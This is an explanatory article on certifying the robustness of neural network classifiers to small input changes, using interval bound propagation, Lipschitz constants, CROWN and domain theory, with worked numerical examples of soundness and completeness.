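# Certifying the robustness of neural networks with interval arithmetic and domain theory: soundness, completeness and their limits

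## What is being certified, and what do "sound" and "complete" mean?

Robustness certification is the part of neural network verification that deals with small changes to a network's input. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a class, such as "stop sign". For many trained networks, a change too small for a person to notice can change that class. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a particular input, no change below a stated size can alter the class, whether the change comes from an attacker, noise or a faulty sensor.

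Such a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. One way to do this is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Domain theory, a mathematical model of computing with approximations, gives conditions under which those ranges contain the true values, and conditions under which they can be made as narrow as one likes. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) combined the two for feedforward networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm bounds how steeply a network's output can change. They proved that the bounds are correct and that, for a broad class of networks, they reach any desired accuracy.

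### Networks and classes

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer forms weighted sums of the numbers coming in, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the results. A last weighted sum gives the output. For an input x and k hidden layers, the computation is:

```
Z₀   = x
Ẑᵢ   = Wᵢ Zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ      for i = 1, …, k
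Zᵢ   = σᵢ(Ẑᵢ)            for i = 1, …, k
N(x) = Wₖ₊₁ Zₖ
```

The matrices Wᵢ hold the weights, the vectors bᵢ hold the added constants (the biases), and σᵢ is the activation function. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, so N is then an ordinary mathematical function that we can prove theorems about. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and this kink causes much of the difficulty in analysing ReLU networks.

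A network that outputs real numbers is a regressor. A classifier is usually a regressor with one output per class, followed by a step that picks the class with the largest output.

A very small classifier is enough to show most of the ideas. It has two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, and two classes, A and B, with the outputs

N_A(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) and N_B(x) = ReLU(x₂).

At the input (0.5, 0.4) the outputs are 1.0 and 0.4. The predicted class is A, with a lead of 0.6.

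### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input to which the classifier assigns a different class. Battista Biggio and colleagues found such inputs while studying attacks on machine-learning systems, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found them independently in deep image classifiers, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Even simple models have them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%.

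Attacks like this one are evidence of fragility, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may succeed. A successful attack at distance 0.3 shows that the smallest harmful change is at most 0.3. A certificate instead gives a lower bound on the smallest harmful change.

The usual measure of distance with interval arithmetic is the maximum norm, which takes the largest change to any single coordinate of the input. If δ is the list of changes, its size is max |δᵢ|. A change of size 0.01 may therefore alter every pixel of an image, each by at most 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this choice by the limited precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. The maximum norm also suits interval arithmetic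 because the points within distance r of an input, its "ball" of radius r, form a box with sides of length 2r.

Robustness can be local or global. A classifier is locally robust, or ε-robust, at an input x if it assigns every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. One can fix ε and ask whether this holds, or fix x and look for a radius at which it holds. Brau and colleagues call the first task verification and the second certification, and they point out that a verifier that always decides correctly can also certify by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii. Global robustness concerns the network's behaviour over its whole input region, typically a large box [−M, M]ⁿ. It has no single reference input, so Zhou and colleagues define it for sets, requiring that a slightly enlarged set of inputs lead to an only slightly enlarged set of outputs. In most of the machine-learning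 literature, "robustness" means local robustness.

### Why slopes need a different norm

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. To turn slopes into a bound on the output, one needs to know how much damage a change of limited size can do. Take a weighted sum with weights w₁, …, wₙ and a change δ whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value. Then

|w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

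Both inequalities become equalities when every δᵢ equals ε with the sign of wᵢ. The worst change therefore moves every input by the full ε, and the output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is why the sum of absolute values is the right measure for gradients when we measure input changes in the maximum norm. It also explains the fragility of high-dimensional models, since the sum has one term per input and can be large even when each term is small.

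The two norms are dual to each other. More generally, the dual of the ℓₚ norm is the norm with exponent q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

If a function is not a plain weighted sum, its slopes differ from place to place. Its Lipschitz constant L over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the region. For a smooth function on a ball, L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient there. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extended this relationship to functions with kinks by using a set of slopes at each kink. In the small classifier above, N_A − N_B is 2x₁ − x₂ near (0.5, 0.4), with gradient (2, −1), so L = 2 + 1 = 3.

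### From a lead to a certified radius

Suppose the classifier predicts class c at the input x₀, and let j be a rival class. Write g = N_c − N_j for the lead of c over j, and m for its value at x₀. If g has Lipschitz constant L around x₀, then for every nearby x

g(x) ≥ m − L·‖x − x₀‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance is less than m/L, so no change smaller than that lets the rival win. With m = 0.6 and L = 3, the certified radius is 0.6/3 = 0.2. No larger radius is possible in this example, because the change (−0.2, +0.2) leads to (0.3, 0.6), where both outputs are 0.6. With more than two classes, one computes m/L for each rival and keeps the smallest value. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw the argument as a double cone with its tip at the current value of g and sides of slope ±L. The graph of g must stay inside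 the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does.

The argument holds only where L holds. Consider a network with a single input, x₀ = 0, and the lead

g(x) = 0.6 − 3·ReLU(x) − 27·ReLU(x − 0.1).

Within distance 0.1 of the input the Lipschitz constant is 3, and dividing the lead by it gives a radius of 0.2 again. But beyond 0.1 the slope steepens to −30 and the lead is gone at x = 0.11, so this radius is too large. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and they avoided the problem by capping the radius. If L is valid on the ball of radius R, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and R, which here is 0.1. One can try different values of R. A larger ball raises the cap but may include steeper parts of the function, so the best R balances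 the two effects.

A constant valid over the whole input region would remove the cap and apply to every input, but it would give a smaller radius. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal classifier is nearly constant over large areas and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions determine the global constant even for inputs far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds on L were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

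The formula for the radius also depends on which function L belongs to. The formula m/L uses the constant of the difference N_c − N_j. Some papers instead use the constant of the whole output vector, measured in the maximum norm. The radius is then m/(2L), because the leading output can fall while the rival output rises. In the small classifier the two outputs have constants 2 and 1, so the vector has constant 2 and the radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15, which is valid but smaller than 0.2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the factor of 2 cannot be improved if only the vector's constant is known. The radius in the example is smaller because the vector's constant leaves out how the two outputs move together.

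None of these radii show whether the predicted class is right. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate shows that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and provably robustly at a fixed ε. Certified accuracy is still much lower than ordinary accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier trained specifically for certification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly, but its certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 is 66.04%.

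### Soundness

A method is sound if its stated bounds always contain the true values, so that it never certifies a false property. For a Lipschitz constant, this requires an upper bound. In the small classifier the true constant is 3. An overestimate of 6 gives a radius of 0.1, which is half the radius the true constant gives but still valid. An underestimate of 2, the result of taking the largest single slope instead of the sum, gives a radius of 0.3. This certificate is false, because the point (0.25, 0.65) lies within that distance and its outputs are 0.5 for A and 0.65 for B. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for a tight upper bound on L, since a lower bound misses real dangers and a very loose upper bound certifies too little to be useful.

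Sampling can easily underestimate the Lipschitz constant L. Weng and colleagues proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates the largest gradient near an input from gradients at random points, using the statistics of extreme values. The score can be computed for large image classifiers, and in their experiments it agreed well with the results of strong attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He composed a fragile network with a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradients at random points are zero and the score indicates extreme robustness, though the network is about as easy to fool as before. A true staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, which puts it outside the theory behind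 CLEVER. Goodfellow addressed this by replacing the jumps with very steep ramps. The function then has an enormous Lipschitz constant, but the narrower the ramps are, the less likely any sample is to land on one. Gradients at sampled points therefore don't establish a bound for every point of the ball, although the formula m/L remains valid.

The same distinction applies to verifiers, programs that take a network, an input and an ε and report whether the class can change. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier outputs "holds". VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, penalises wrong answers heavily. In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search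 may miss the true extremes and give an output range that is too narrow.

### Completeness

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always outputs "unknown" is sound. Completeness also requires the method to succeed, but papers use the word for substantively different guarantees.

In the verification literature, "complete" usually means that the verifier decides every case. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds. They list termination as a separate requirement. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, a complete verifier outputs "not verified" only when an adversarial example exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. A verifier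 that always terminates with a correct yes or no can be called decision-complete. Asked whether the class can change within ε of (0.5, 0.4), such a verifier outputs "no" for ε = 0.19 and "yes" for ε = 0.21.

The guarantee assumes unlimited time, and the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. VNN-COMP 2026 included problems built from networks that are hard to verify in limited time. Ladner and colleagues report that for one of these networks, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, reached a 1,000-second limit without an answer on 1,433 of 10,000 test images. Other tools are not designed to be decision-complete. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives an answer.

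Zhou and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense. Their algorithm computes an interval containing the Lipschitz constant, and it is complete in the limit, meaning that the interval shrinks to the true value as the computing effort grows. For L = 3, it might produce [2, 4], then [2.9, 3.1], then [2.99, 3.01]. The upper ends give certified radii of 0.15, about 0.194 and about 0.199, which are all valid and get closer to 0.2.

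A bound is exact if it equals the true value, so here an exact computation ends and returns L = 3. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, finds the steepest slope of a ReLU network (its Lipschitz constant) by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is exact for almost all ReLU networks, but takes exponential time in the worst case. If stopped early, it still gives a valid upper bound, so the result is sound but may not be exact.

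A method can be complete in one of these senses without being complete in another. Suppose we want to verify that L ≤ 3, and L is exactly 3. A method that is complete in the limit can produce upper bounds of 3.1, 3.01, 3.001 and so on forever without ever proving the inequality. For almost any other threshold, it decides after finitely many steps, because the interval containing L eventually lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

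An exact Lipschitz constant does not always decide robustness either. Consider the input x₀ = 0 and the lead g(x) = 0.6 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1). The lead stays at 0.6 until x = 0.1 and reaches zero only at x = 0.3, so the class is safe for every change smaller than 0.3. On any ball around x₀ with radius greater than 0.1, the exact constant is L = 3, which certifies a radius of only 0.6/3 = 0.2. The certificate falls short because L measures only the steepest slope, not how much of the ball is flat. A decision-complete verifier would certify a radius of 0.29.

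## How does interval arithmetic bound what a network can output?

Interval arithmetic bounds the output directly, without using the slope. In the last example, the lead was g(x) = 0.6 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1). If x lies in [−r, r] with r > 0.1, then x − 0.1 lies in [−r − 0.1, r − 0.1], its ReLU lies in [0, r − 0.1], and g(x) lies between 0.6 − 3(r − 0.1) and 0.6. The lower bound is positive for every r below 0.3, so this certifies the full radius of 0.3, while the Lipschitz constant certified only 0.2. The same procedure works for a whole network, though the bounds are usually looser.

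### The rules

Interval arithmetic replaces each operation on numbers by an operation on intervals:

```
[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
w·[a, b]        = [wa, wb]  if w ≥ 0
w·[a, b]        = [wb, wa]  if w < 0
σ([a, b])       = [σ(a), σ(b)]  if σ never decreases
```

Multiplying by a negative number swaps the two ends, which is also why subtraction pairs a with d. The last rule covers ReLU and the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions. It does not cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. On [−2, 0] its values at the ends are about −0.05 and 0, so a bound computed from the ends alone would miss the minimum. A correct bound also needs the value at the turning point. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that this still takes little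 computation for any activation function made of finitely many rising and falling pieces.

The product of the intervals [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. Bounding a network's slopes requires this rule, but bounding its output does not, because the weights are fixed numbers.

The width of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end. The width of w₁X + w₂Y is |w₁| times the width of X plus |w₂| times the width of Y. Because of the absolute values, the widths add even when the quantities would cancel. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, proved this formula and many related facts in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

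### One layer at a time

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules to a network layer by layer, in one pass. Suppose that the values entering a layer lie in a box with lower ends l and upper ends u. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. The weighted sums then lie between

```
lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b
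```

If a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 2], its output is at least 2·0 − 3·2 + 1 = −5 and at most 2·1 − 3·0 + 1 = 3. ReLU maps the interval [−5, 3] to [0, 3].

One can also describe the box by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer then becomes

```
centre = Wμ + b
radius = |W|r
```

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example the centre is 2·0.5 − 3·1 + 1 = −1 and the radius is 2·0.5 + 3·1 = 4, which gives [−5, 3] again.

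Bounding a layer's weighted sums takes four matrix products if each interval is written as its lower and upper ends, and two if it is written as its centre and radius. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses centre and radius for the weighted sums and switches to lower and upper ends for the activation functions. An ordinary forward pass takes one product per layer, so interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

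To certify a class, we apply IBP to its lead over each rival. If the lower bound is positive, the class outscores that rival everywhere in the box. If the upper bound is negative, the rival outscores the class everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the bounds are inconclusive. In the earlier two-class network, the inputs lie within ε of (0.5, 0.4), and the lower bound on the lead is 2(0.5 − ε) − (0.4 + ε) = 0.6 − 3ε. This is positive for ε < 0.2, and 0.2 is the true radius.

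### Why the bounds are sound

Let B₀ be the input box and Bᵢ the box that IBP computes for the values Zᵢ after layer i. One can prove by induction over the layers that Zᵢ(x) lies in Bᵢ for every x in B₀ and every i.

For i = 0 the claim holds because Z₀(x) = x. Now assume that z = Zᵢ₋₁(x) lies in Bᵢ₋₁, with lower ends l and upper ends u. Take one neuron of the next layer with weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b. If wⱼ ≥ 0, then wⱼlⱼ ≤ wⱼzⱼ ≤ wⱼuⱼ. If wⱼ < 0, then wⱼuⱼ ≤ wⱼzⱼ ≤ wⱼlⱼ. Adding these inequalities over j and adding b shows that the neuron's weighted sum lies between the two ends that IBP computed. The activation function never decreases, so applying it to all three numbers keeps them in order. Hence Zᵢ(x) lies in Bᵢ. The same argument applies to the final weighted sum, so N(x) lies in the output interval.

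*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves soundness by breaking the network's computation into small steps, such as copying a value, scaling it or adding two values. Each step is sound, and so is any chain of sound steps. Anyone who adds a new type of layer therefore only has to check the rule for that layer.

Soundness can also be proved without analysing the network's internals. IBP returns the exact output when the box is a single point, and if one input box lies inside another, its output box lies inside the other's output box. For any x in B₀, the one-point box {x} lies inside B₀, so N(x) lies inside the result for B₀. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, quote the general version from Ramon Moore's work as the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.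 An interval extension of a function is a function on boxes that encloses all the original function's values and agrees with it at single points. The containment property concerns an order on intervals, which is the starting point of the domain-theoretic account.

Both proofs assume exact arithmetic. On a computer, the ends have to be rounded outward for the conclusion to survive.

### Splitting the input

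Soundness gives no guarantee about tightness. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [0, 1].

Both ReLU inputs are always nonnegative here, so N(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. IBP computes [1, 2] for the first neuron and [0, 1] for the second, and their difference is [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. This interval contains the true value 1 but also 0, so it does not prove that N is positive.

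Splitting the input helps. On [0, 0.5] the neurons have the bounds [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], with difference [0.5, 1.5]. On [0.5, 1] they have the bounds [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], and the difference is again [0.5, 1.5]. Both results are positive and the halves cover the whole input interval, so N is positive on [0, 1]. In general, a piece of width h gives [1 − h, 1 + h], and the overestimate halves each time we halve the pieces:

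| Number of pieces | Bounds on N | Width beyond the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 2 |
| 2 | [0.5, 1.5] | 1 |
| 4 | [0.75, 1.25] | 0.5 |
| 8 | [0.875, 1.125] | 0.25 |

A theorem of Moore's extends this to other functions. It requires that shrinking a box never enlarges the result, and that, for some constant L, a box of width w (its longest side) always gives a result of width at most L·w. We can then cut every side of an input box of width w into M equal parts, apply the interval method to each small box, and take the union of the results. The union is wider than the true range by at most 2Lw/M.

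Each small result has width at most Lw/M and contains at least one true value, so it can extend beyond either end of the true range by at most Lw/M. The factor of 2 comes from adding the possible excess at both ends. Brucker and Stell's Isabelle development contains a checked proof of this theorem for functions of one variable.

The constant L is a property of the interval method and can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. A weighted sum multiplies the width of a box by at most the largest row sum of |W|, and ReLU never widens an interval. For a ReLU network, L is therefore at most the product of these largest row sums over all layers. In the example, the product is 1·2 = 2, although N is constant on [0, 1] and so has Lipschitz constant 0 there. Two networks that compute the same function can thus need very different amounts of splitting.

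*An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler* gives the corresponding result for functions built from elementary operations, and it requires every sub-expression to be Lipschitz, not just the whole function. For example, √x − √x is always 0, but √x is infinitely steep at 0. On [0, h] interval arithmetic gives [−√h, √h], so halving the overestimate requires pieces a quarter as wide. Feedforward networks with the usual activation functions don't have this problem.

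Neural networks have many inputs, and cutting each side of the input box into M parts gives Mⁿ boxes for n inputs. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every side once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers therefore split a box only when they have to, in a procedure called branch and bound. To prove that g ≥ 0 on a box, the program computes bounds on g. If the lower bound is at least 0, it discards the box as proved. If the upper bound is negative, it stops, because every point of the box is a counterexample. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and continues with the halves.

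Boetius and colleagues give IBP with repeated bisection as an example of a complete verifier. But as with the earlier bound L ≤ 3, it may never decide the borderline case, here a minimum of exactly 0. For g(x) = N(x) − 1, where N is the network above, a piece of width h always gives the interval [−h, h], so the program splits forever.

Many verifiers for ReLU networks split on neurons instead of inputs. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a ReLU ambiguous if the bounds on its input lie on both sides of 0, and they split each ambiguous ReLU into a negative and a positive case. Because the network has finitely many neurons, repeated splitting eventually leaves none ambiguous. On each remaining region, the network is then a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and linear programming can find its minimum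 exactly.

### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

Interval arithmetic overestimates the output in the example because it treats repeated uses of one quantity as if they were independent. This is called the dependency problem. To reach the upper end 2, the first neuron would need x = 1 and the second would need x = 0 at the same time. The simplest case is x − x, which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because the subtraction rule doesn't account for both intervals describing the same number.

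Mirman and colleagues' breakdown into small steps shows that the information is lost when a number x is copied into a pair (x, x). If x ranges over [0, 1], the possible pairs form the diagonal of a square, but the smallest box around them is the whole square. The later subtraction is exact for the square. In the small two-class network, each input reaches the output along a single path, so nothing is copied and the bounds are exact.

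Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of the problem by merging the last layer with the comparison between outputs, which never makes the bound worse. Suppose the last hidden layer has values z₁ in [0, 1] and z₂ in [0.5, 1], and the outputs are N_c = z₁ + z₂ and N_j = z₁. Bounding the outputs separately gives [0.5, 2] and [0, 1], so the lower end of the lead, N_c − N_j, is −0.5. If we subtract the weights first, the lead is z₂, with lower end 0.5. The same trick doesn't work in earlier layers, because activation functions stand between the weighted sums.

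The wrapping effect is the same loss seen geometrically. A weighted-sum layer can tilt a box, and IBP then encloses the tilted set in a new upright box. Turning a square by 45 degrees and boxing it makes it √2 times as wide. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but boxing it after every turn makes it (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses this example, which also goes back to Moore, for a square moving along the solutions of a differential equation. The true square keeps its width of 0.1, while the boxed one reaches 1.6 after one revolution.

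In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculated how fast the boxes widen when each layer applies a random rotation or reflection in n dimensions, with no activation functions. Such a layer preserves all distances, but enclosing its output in a box multiplies the width by about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for n = 100. After five such layers, the IBP box is about 32,000 times as wide as the input box, whereas the smallest box around the true output is only about 8 times as wide.

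The growth is exponential in the number of layers. This calculation covers only linear layers. The boxes can grow more slowly in real networks, because a ReLU cuts off the negative part of an interval and training can favour weights that keep the boxes small. But Krukowski and colleagues conclude that IBP is usually too loose to certify much for networks trained without regard to interval bounds.

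### Tighter shapes and what they cost

IBP is a case of abstract interpretation, a general method for analysing programs. Abstract interpretation encloses the possible values of a program's variables in sets of some simple shape, which in IBP are boxes. It replaces each operation of the program with an operation on these sets that never leaves out a possible value. The induction proof of soundness also works for any other shape, provided that each layer's rule is sound for that shape.

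Zonotopes, the sets produced by stretching, flattening or tilting a box with a linear map, avoid the wrapping effect in linear layers. Affine arithmetic represents them by writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables t₁, …, tₘ, each between −1 and 1. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the gain with A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z range over [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds A + B by [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic first adds the expressions to get 2 + z, which gives the exact bound [1, 3]. For the network N on [0, 1], we write x = 0.5 + 0.5t. The neurons then have the values 1.5 + 0.5t and 0.5 + 0.5t, so their difference is 1.

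An ambiguous ReLU introduces an error, since no zonotope matches its bent graph. The usual remedy is to replace the ReLU with a straight line plus a new variable for the difference. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so we can write it as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25t′, where t′ is a new variable in [−1, 1].

Every ambiguous neuron adds a variable, and each weighted sum must update the coefficients of all the variables. With m variables, a layer takes about as much computation as m + 1 ordinary forward passes through it, and an image of 784 pixels starts with 784 variables. The amount of computation also varies with the input, because different inputs produce different numbers of ambiguous neurons. Krukowski and colleagues tried a second representation, doubletons, which gave bounds of similar quality but was orders of magnitude slower on large networks.

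Another approach uses linear bounds. For an ambiguous ReLU with input bounds l < 0 < u, the smallest convex set containing its graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Combining the triangles of all neurons gives a linear program, which can be slow to solve. CROWN, a widely used method, keeps the upper edge of each triangle and replaces the two lower edges with one line αx, where α is between 0 and 1. By default, α = 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and α = 1 otherwise, but a program can also search for the best α. CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer, until it has two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output.

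On [−1, 1] the second neuron of N is ambiguous. CROWN's default lines give ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, so N(x) lies between 0.5x + 0.5 and x + 1, and therefore in [0, 2]. Setting α = 1 changes the lower line to x, which reduces the upper bound on N(x) to (x + 1) − x = 1, its exact maximum.

| Method | N on [0, 1] | N on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| IBP | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
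| Zonotopes | [1, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds, default α | [1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Linear bounds, best α | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |

Zhou and colleagues rank boxes, zonotopes and polytopes (sets with flat faces in any direction) in order of increasing accuracy and decreasing efficiency. This ranking is a tendency and can fail for single neurons. For one ReLU on [−1, 1], IBP gives the exact range [0, 1], while the zonotope above extends down to −0.5.

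Linear bounds can get worse on a smaller box. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU. On [−3, 2], CROWN's lower bound is 0, but on [−1, 2], α switches to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. CROWN therefore lacks the "smaller in, smaller out" property that IBP has. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds still converge under splitting, because they always lie inside those of a cruder method to which Moore's theorem applies.

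Most of CROWN's computation goes into the hidden layers. It needs bounds l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. Full CROWN computes these bounds by running the backward calculation for each layer in turn, with a separate pair of lines for every neuron. A variant, CROWN-IBP, reduces the computation by taking these bounds from IBP.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that the full form can be very slow on networks that read text step by step, which are not feedforward. On one such model, a Mamba network, CROWN finished for only 5 of 30 short documents, taking a median of 1,268 seconds per bound, and timed out on the other 25. On several other models in the study, it finished for every short document.

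## What does domain theory add to interval arithmetic?

Domain theory adds a test of whether an interval method can converge. Moore's theorem guarantees convergence for methods that widen a box by at most a constant factor. Domain theory replaces this requirement with a weaker one, Scott continuity, which also applies to sets that are not boxes. On bounded input regions, Scott continuity is equivalent to robustness to small changes in the input set.

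### Ordering approximations by information

Suppose a program computes √2 digit by digit. It outputs the intervals [1, 2], [1.4, 1.5], [1.41, 1.42], [1.414, 1.415] and so on. The program never finishes, but every interval contains √2, and √2 is the only number in all of them.

Domain theory puts intervals and real numbers into one ordered set by treating each number as a single-point interval. We write X ⊑ Y, "Y carries at least as much information as X", if Y is a subset of X, so smaller intervals are higher in the order. The whole real line is the least element because it gives no information, and the single-point intervals are the maximal elements.

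A collection of elements is directed if it is nonempty and any two of its elements have a common refinement within the collection. The simplest example is a nested sequence of intervals. The limit of a directed collection is its least upper bound, which for closed bounded intervals is their intersection. This limit can contain more than one point. For example, the intervals [−1/2ⁿ, 1 + 1/2ⁿ] have the limit [0, 1].

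A domain must contain the limits of all its directed collections. The finite strings of 0s and 1s, ordered by "is a beginning of", don't satisfy this, because 0, 00, 000, … has no limit until we add the infinite strings. Open intervals don't satisfy it either, since (0, 1), (0, 1/2), (0, 1/4), … have no point in common. Nonempty compact sets, which in n-dimensional space are the nonempty closed and bounded sets, avoid the problem because nested ones always share at least one point.

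### Why containment is not enough

The interval [0, 1] lies inside [0, 2], so [0, 2] ⊑ [0, 1]. Suppose a program's results are [−1, 2], [−0.5, 1.5], [−0.25, 1.25] and so on, with limit [0, 1]. The limit lies in [0, 2], but no finite stage proves this, because the lower end is always negative. The program can prove that the limit lies in [−0.1, 2] as soon as it reaches [−0.0625, 1.0625].

The way-below relation captures this difference. An element x is way below y, written x ≪ y, if every directed collection whose limit carries at least as much information as y already has a member that carries at least as much information as x. In other words, any computation that converges to y passes x after finitely many steps. Zhou and colleagues use the following description for compact sets:

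K₁ ≪ K₂ exactly when K₂ lies in the interior of K₁.

The interior of [0, 2] is (0, 2), which does not contain 0, so [0, 2] is not way below [0, 1]. The wider interval [−0.1, 2] is way below [0, 1], because its interior contains all of [0, 1].

To see why the description is correct, suppose K₂ lies in the interior of K₁, and take nested compact sets whose intersection lies inside K₂. The parts of these sets outside the interior of K₁ are also compact and nested, and they have no point in common. So one of these parts is empty, and from then on the nested sets lie inside K₁. If K₂ instead contains a point on the boundary of K₁, then K₂ with a margin around it does not fit inside K₁, however thin the margin.

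The earlier borderline case, proving L ≤ 3 when L is exactly 3, is an example of this, because 3 lies in the interval (−∞, 3] but not in its interior.

If all inputs come from a region such as [−2, 2], the interior is taken relative to that region. The interval [0, 2] is then way below [1, 2], because no input is greater than 2.

### Three domains for computing with sets

A computer can only store objects with finite descriptions, so the order must contain simple elements that approximate all the others. A basis is a set of elements such that every element of the order is the limit of the basis elements way below it. The intervals with rational endpoints form a basis for the set of all intervals. For example, the rational intervals with √2 strictly inside shrink to √2. There are countably many rational intervals, and a program can list them all.

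A domain is an ordered set with a least element, limits for all directed collections, and a basis. Zhou and colleagues use three domains of sets in n-dimensional space, each with the whole space as its least element. They differ in how closely they can describe a set, here the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1):

| Elements of the domain | A countable basis | Best description of the two points |
|---|---|---|
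| Boxes | Boxes with rational corners | The unit square |
| Convex compact sets | Convex polytopes with rational corners | The line segment between them |
| Compact sets | Finite unions of boxes with rational corners | The two points themselves |

Compact sets suit definitions and proofs, because the set of a continuous network's outputs can have almost any shape. We use convex sets to collect the slopes of a network at a kink. Programs mostly use boxes, because they take little memory and are quick to combine.

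Replacing a compact set K with the smallest box around it, K□, discards K's shape. But Zhou and colleagues prove that a box is way below K exactly when it is way below K□, so the replacement loses nothing if the only aim is to prove that a result lies inside a given box.

A finite string is way below itself, since a computation that converges to 010 must output 010 at some stage, but among the boxes only the least element is way below itself. A program that computes a real number by shrinking boxes around it may converge to the number without ever reaching it.

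### Scott continuity, and why computable maps have it

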